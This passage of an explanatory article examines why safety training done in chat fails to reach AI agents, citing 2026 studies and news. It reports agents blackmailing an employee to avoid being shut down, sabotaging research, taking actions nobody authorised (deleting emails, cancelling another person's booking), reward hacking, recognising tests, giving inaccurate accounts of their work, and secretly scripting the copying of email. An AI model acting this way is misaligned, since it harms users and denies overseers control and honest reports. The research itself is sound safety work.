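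The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat stopped between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool at all. The weaker refusal signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

An agent can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same response. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found such cases in all six models they tested. A total of 219 remained under system prompts that stressed safety. A rater who read only the text would have approved of these responses.

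### The blackmail tests

Unlike those experiments, Anthropic's blackmail tests don't involve a user asking for something harmful, which makes them harder. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests and the company's attempts to correct the behavior they revealed.

In one fictional scenario, an agent has the goal of serving American interests and can read a company's email. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests. In a typical justification, the model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" but reasoned that a decommissioned agent could no longer serve its goal. Two related tests gave the agent a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Anthropic calls all three tests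 *honeypots* because each tempts the agent with an unethical way to reach its goal.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three reasons the Claude 4 models might have done this. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training in other skills might have generalised badly. The third possibility was that the safety training had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, with no tool use.

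One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Its safety training had evidently become tied to a character called Claude and influenced the model less when it played another character. The model still sabotaged research fairly often under its own name. Misconduct also fell during further reinforcement learning instead of rising, which counts against the first two explanations.

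This makes the diagnosis plausible but doesn't prove it. Most of the experiments show that better data reduces the misconduct, which could be true whatever caused the misconduct. A more direct test would be to train two versions of Claude 4 that differ only in whether the alignment data includes tools.

### Refusals without reasons, and reasons without refusals

The researchers tried the obvious fix, which was to train on scenarios like the honeypot tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Further training on these responses reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on the three tests only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right decision in a situation very similar to the tests.

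The researchers then produced the responses with extra instructions in Claude's system prompt, for example to be transparent, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant made the same decision as before, but it now discussed its ethical obligations, whereas earlier responses had often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

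| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens, in millions | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good decisions in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| Good decisions with ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The advice in the last row comes from ordinary chats in which the *user* has the ethical problem and the assistant has no tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why such a decision should involve operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval. (The post's introduction says that this dataset reduced misconduct to zero, but its detailed results imply about 1%.)

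Chat data can improve an agent's conduct, so Claude 4 evidently lacked more than examples with tools in them. Training on the advice also did better than training on the honeypot data on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots had made the test results look much better without reducing misconduct on those held-out measures. A developer who relied on the honeypots would therefore have lost the ability to detect the remaining problem.

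Anthropic's released models follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

### Were the reasons responsible?

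Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Their data fit this conclusion, but the extra instructions changed the assistant's actions as well as its reasons. In one response written with those instructions, the assistant planned to document the problem, state its objection and raise it through proper channels. Some of the improvement may come from better actions like these. Attaching the same ethical reasoning to the wrong scenarios would have been a useful control. A similar control would have been useful for the human explanations that taught GPT-4o when to make exceptions.

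To produce the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Claude should think, behave and weigh its goals. Claude then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no training at all. The unrevised answers presumably gave reasons too. If so, including reasons does little unless they are good ones.

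Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the corrected advice, even though it was the same model that misbehaved in 22% of tests. It could apply the constitution well when given the text, and training on its own revised answers made it more likely to do so without the text. Similarly, Claude 2's reward model detected truthfulness better when the prompt included a request for it.

### Stories, documents and tools that nobody used

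If Claude falls back on its original training text in unfamiliar situations, changing that text should help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a model on AI-written documents before it learned to chat. Some documents discussed the constitution in the form of blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts. Others were stories about AI characters who behave well, many of them about nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. None targeted the blackmail scenario. A large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because this model had received only generic chat training, and because the figure covers blackmail alone.)

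Models trained on the documents began reinforcement learning with less misconduct than models that weren't, and the difference persisted as training continued. But they still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, so the documents hadn't fully attached these views to the model itself. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered the two questions differently.

The last experiment is the most relevant to chat-based feedback. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness mostly used simple conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The researchers left the requests unchanged but added tool descriptions, which were never useful for the task, and longer, more varied system prompts. The model's behaviour on the honeypots then improved faster during training.

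A likely explanation is that the original data didn't teach the model to apply what it learned when tools were present. Once some of the conversations included tools, their presence no longer distinguished everyday work from situations that call for caution. However, the effect was modest. The post's introduction describes a substantial reduction in misconduct, but the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The system prompts changed at the same time as the tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

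### Human principles rather than human ratings

People had little direct part in producing these examples. Claude proposed the scenarios and wrote, criticised and revised the answers, and another model filtered out the bad decisions. Human judgement entered through the constitution, the instructions for generating data and the choice of which results to pursue. The experiments are therefore evidence about the value of reasons and varied coverage, but much weaker evidence about whether more human ratings would have helped.

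The researchers also tried choosing training examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF (other developers call this a reward model). This did even worse than the simple filter that produced the 15%. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these scenarios. If chat data had left both with this weakness, more reinforcement learning on the preference model's scores would not have corrected it.

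But nobody in these experiments asked people to compare complete agent runs with and without blackmail. Almost any rater would reject the blackmail, and a reward model trained on such comparisons might do much better. Cases where raters see only a reassuring final report would be harder.

### Misconduct that survives chat training

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training environment rewards cheating. Anthropic had studied that problem in November 2025, when MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models that exploited flawed rewards in real coding environments. The models then misbehaved in other ways that nobody had rewarded, and the researchers applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training reduced misconduct to zero on chat-like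 tests but left up to 70% of the original misconduct on some tests with agents.

MacDiarmid and colleagues call this *context-dependent misalignment*. The 70% is the worst result rather than a typical one, but it is the clearest case in which RLHF appeared to correct a model but did so mainly in the kind of situation the feedback covered. Anyone who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that RLHF had fully corrected it.

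Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code, which makes it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful chat answers. Afterwards, the model gave almost no bad answers to standard test questions, but it gave them about ten times as often when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format.

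The higher rate was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. The chat training had removed nearly all the misconduct in both contexts. The difference was much larger when the insecure code and the good chats were mixed in one training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of those with the code-like prompt. The model could fit all its data simply by behaving badly around code and well elsewhere.

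GPT-4o also learned from these chats by imitating their model-written answers, not from human comparisons, and the trigger was a text format rather than access to tools. The experiment supports the idea that good conduct can depend on context, but it isn't a replication of the result with agents.

Researchers also disagree about how often learned cheating spreads. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained to exploit rewards using only reinforcement learning sometimes found new tricks in new environments but did not become more broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also trained their model on AI-written documents, which might explain the difference. If the misconduct doesn't spread, chat-based feedback has less to correct, but this result does not show that such feedback would affect an agent's behaviour.

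MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits the cheating so that the model doesn't learn to see itself as dishonest. This reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%. But in their own fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar to the training prompt could bring the bad behaviour back. Sometimes even a prompt that meant the opposite of the training instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", did so.

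### How training can select a policy that fails elsewhere

Why might feedback in one context fail to change behaviour in another? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple mechanism. Suppose that a model behaves like a mixture of several policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

so that it follows policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$. Each policy may act differently in different contexts. If training changes only the weights, it will favour whichever policies earn the most reward in training, along with anything they do elsewhere.

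To demonstrate this, the researchers taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. The model then introduced itself as each character about half the time. Next, the researchers rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. It adopted Alice's character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. When the researchers rewarded answers to B instead, the model adopted Bob's character.

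The result is less surprising than it may seem, because the researchers built the model without a character who answers both kinds of question. A more realistic model might contain one. In that case the feedback alone can't separate her from Alice, since both earn full reward on A, and the starting weights become decisive. Barzdukas and colleagues write the weights as $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Training then changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

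$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar R),$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward and $\bar R$ is the average for the mixture. If two policies share the highest reward, the one with the larger weight grows faster, so its lead keeps increasing.

This example applies the formula to a model that trains only on chat, using invented starting weights. Good conduct in chat scores 1 and bad conduct scores 0.

| Policy | Weight at the start | Weight when training has almost removed bad conduct in chat |
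|---|---|---|
| Good in chat, bad with tools | 60% | 90% |
| Good in both | 20% | 9% |
| Bad in both | 20% | 1% |

Chat training raises good conduct in chat from 80% to 99% but lowers good conduct with tools from 20% to 9%. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, ordinary comparisons left the odds between the intended concept and the proxy unchanged. Here they worsen the odds from 1:3 to about 1:10. If the policy that is good in both settings had started with the larger weight, chat training would have strengthened it instead.

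This would explain two of Anthropic's results. Stories about well-behaved AI could raise the starting weight of policies that behave well everywhere, and adding tools to the training could lower the reward of policies that behave well only when they have no tools. But this is an analogy. Nobody has shown that Claude is a mixture of fixed policies, and most training probably changes the policies as well as their weights.

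Barzdukas and colleagues also tested regularly retraining a model on recent tasks. They built three policies that answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 mostly selected the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions selected the one with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because none of the policies could answer them. The experiment shows how a developer could correct each failure after it appears and still be unprepared for the next one, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

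### Tests that the developer wrote and the model may recognise

Most of the evidence that these repairs work comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on the honeypots, but caution that this result on the current tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, and warn that other developers may get different results with other training systems.

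Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. In one analysis they cite, Greenblatt and Pan (2025) argue that Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in evaluations seriously undermined its alignment tests, and that training on such tests seems to have caused the problem. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models trained on artificial honeypots, so its near-zero rate of blackmail may be partly due to its having learned to recognise them.

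As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used experimental models that had finished their original training before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so that training couldn't have included reports of the scenario. A model can still detect that a story about an affair and an imminent shutdown is contrived, which could distort the results in either direction. If, as the researchers suspect, Claude blackmailed Kyle because it treated the prompt as the opening of a thriller, it might blackmail people less often in a real office.

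This problem affects the advice data less, because that data doesn't resemble the tests. A model couldn't have learned to spot honeypots from conversations about power grids and copyright disputes. It might still recognize the tests, but recognition alone is less likely to explain the improvement.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Blackmail is rare. A more ordinary failure is for an agent to do something harmless or even useful that the user never authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The deleted emails were only promotions, so a test for damage would not detect the problem.

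To build their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, the researchers collected 44 real cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran four recent models on every task in three software environments, at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

Overall, agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). Whether the unauthorised action would do direct harm also made little difference (17.9% when it would, 20.8% when it wouldn't). Agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their environment (17.6%). The researchers suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. If so, "avoid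 harm" is serving as a proxy for "do what the user authorised", and the deleted promotions are a case that distinguishes the two.

The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks come from known failures, each includes some pressure to overstep, and the software leaves the unauthorised action possible by design. A developer could block many such actions with ordinary access controls.

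Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This is only a correlation, and agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to notice. But *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that when models act, they ask for permission less often than their own judgements about the same kind of situation imply they should, which suggests that agents ask too seldom. As with rules and exceptions, a model can judge correctly and still act differently, so feedback on what it says about asking permission could leave its behaviour unchanged.

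User reports show the same pattern. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies complaints about agents in real use. Agents went beyond the intended task in 498 reports (7.5%) and took consequential steps without asking in 276 (4.2%). They asked unnecessary questions in only 81 (1.2%). People are probably more likely to post about a deleted file than about an annoying question, so the true ratio may be less lopsided.

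The trend is harder to measure. According to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and identified 698 incidents in which deployed systems acted against users' intentions or concealed what they had done. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold in five months, while online discussion of the subject rose 1.7-fold. A later analysis found that the total had levelled off but serious incidents had become about seven times as frequent. These counts depend on what people choose to share, and growing use of agents could raise them even if each agent behaved no worse.

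ITWeb gives the example of a man in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his agent whether it could move him up, and it reported that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place. It couldn't undo the cancellation. The booking system didn't check whose reservation a user was cancelling, so the only safeguard was the agent's judgement of what he had authorised.

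### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. In some tests it went beyond its task without checking back, and in some it didn't accurately disclose its actions.

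According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Persistence and overreach may be connected, since an agent that learns to finish the job no matter what has less reason to stop at the limits of its authority. Jain mentioned a trade-off involving safety and alignment, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that shows whether persistence and overreach are connected. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them.

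The decision shows that a leading developer had not reliably solved the problem by late 2026. The role of human feedback is unclear because the reports don't describe the model's training. In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. This time, testing found problems with the model's conduct that stopped the release.

The model's inaccurate reports of its own actions may matter more for feedback than its overreach, because a rater can't penalise what the agent's summary leaves out, as with the assistant that hid installation errors. Reviewing the record of tool calls would reveal the omission, if someone has time to read it.

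Training meant to make an agent safer can also go wrong. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After a context reset cleared its working memory of a task, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and no email was sent. OpenAI suspects, but says it is uncertain, that the behaviour came from training to resist *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. If so, learning to recognise attacks may have taught the agent something about how to carry them out.
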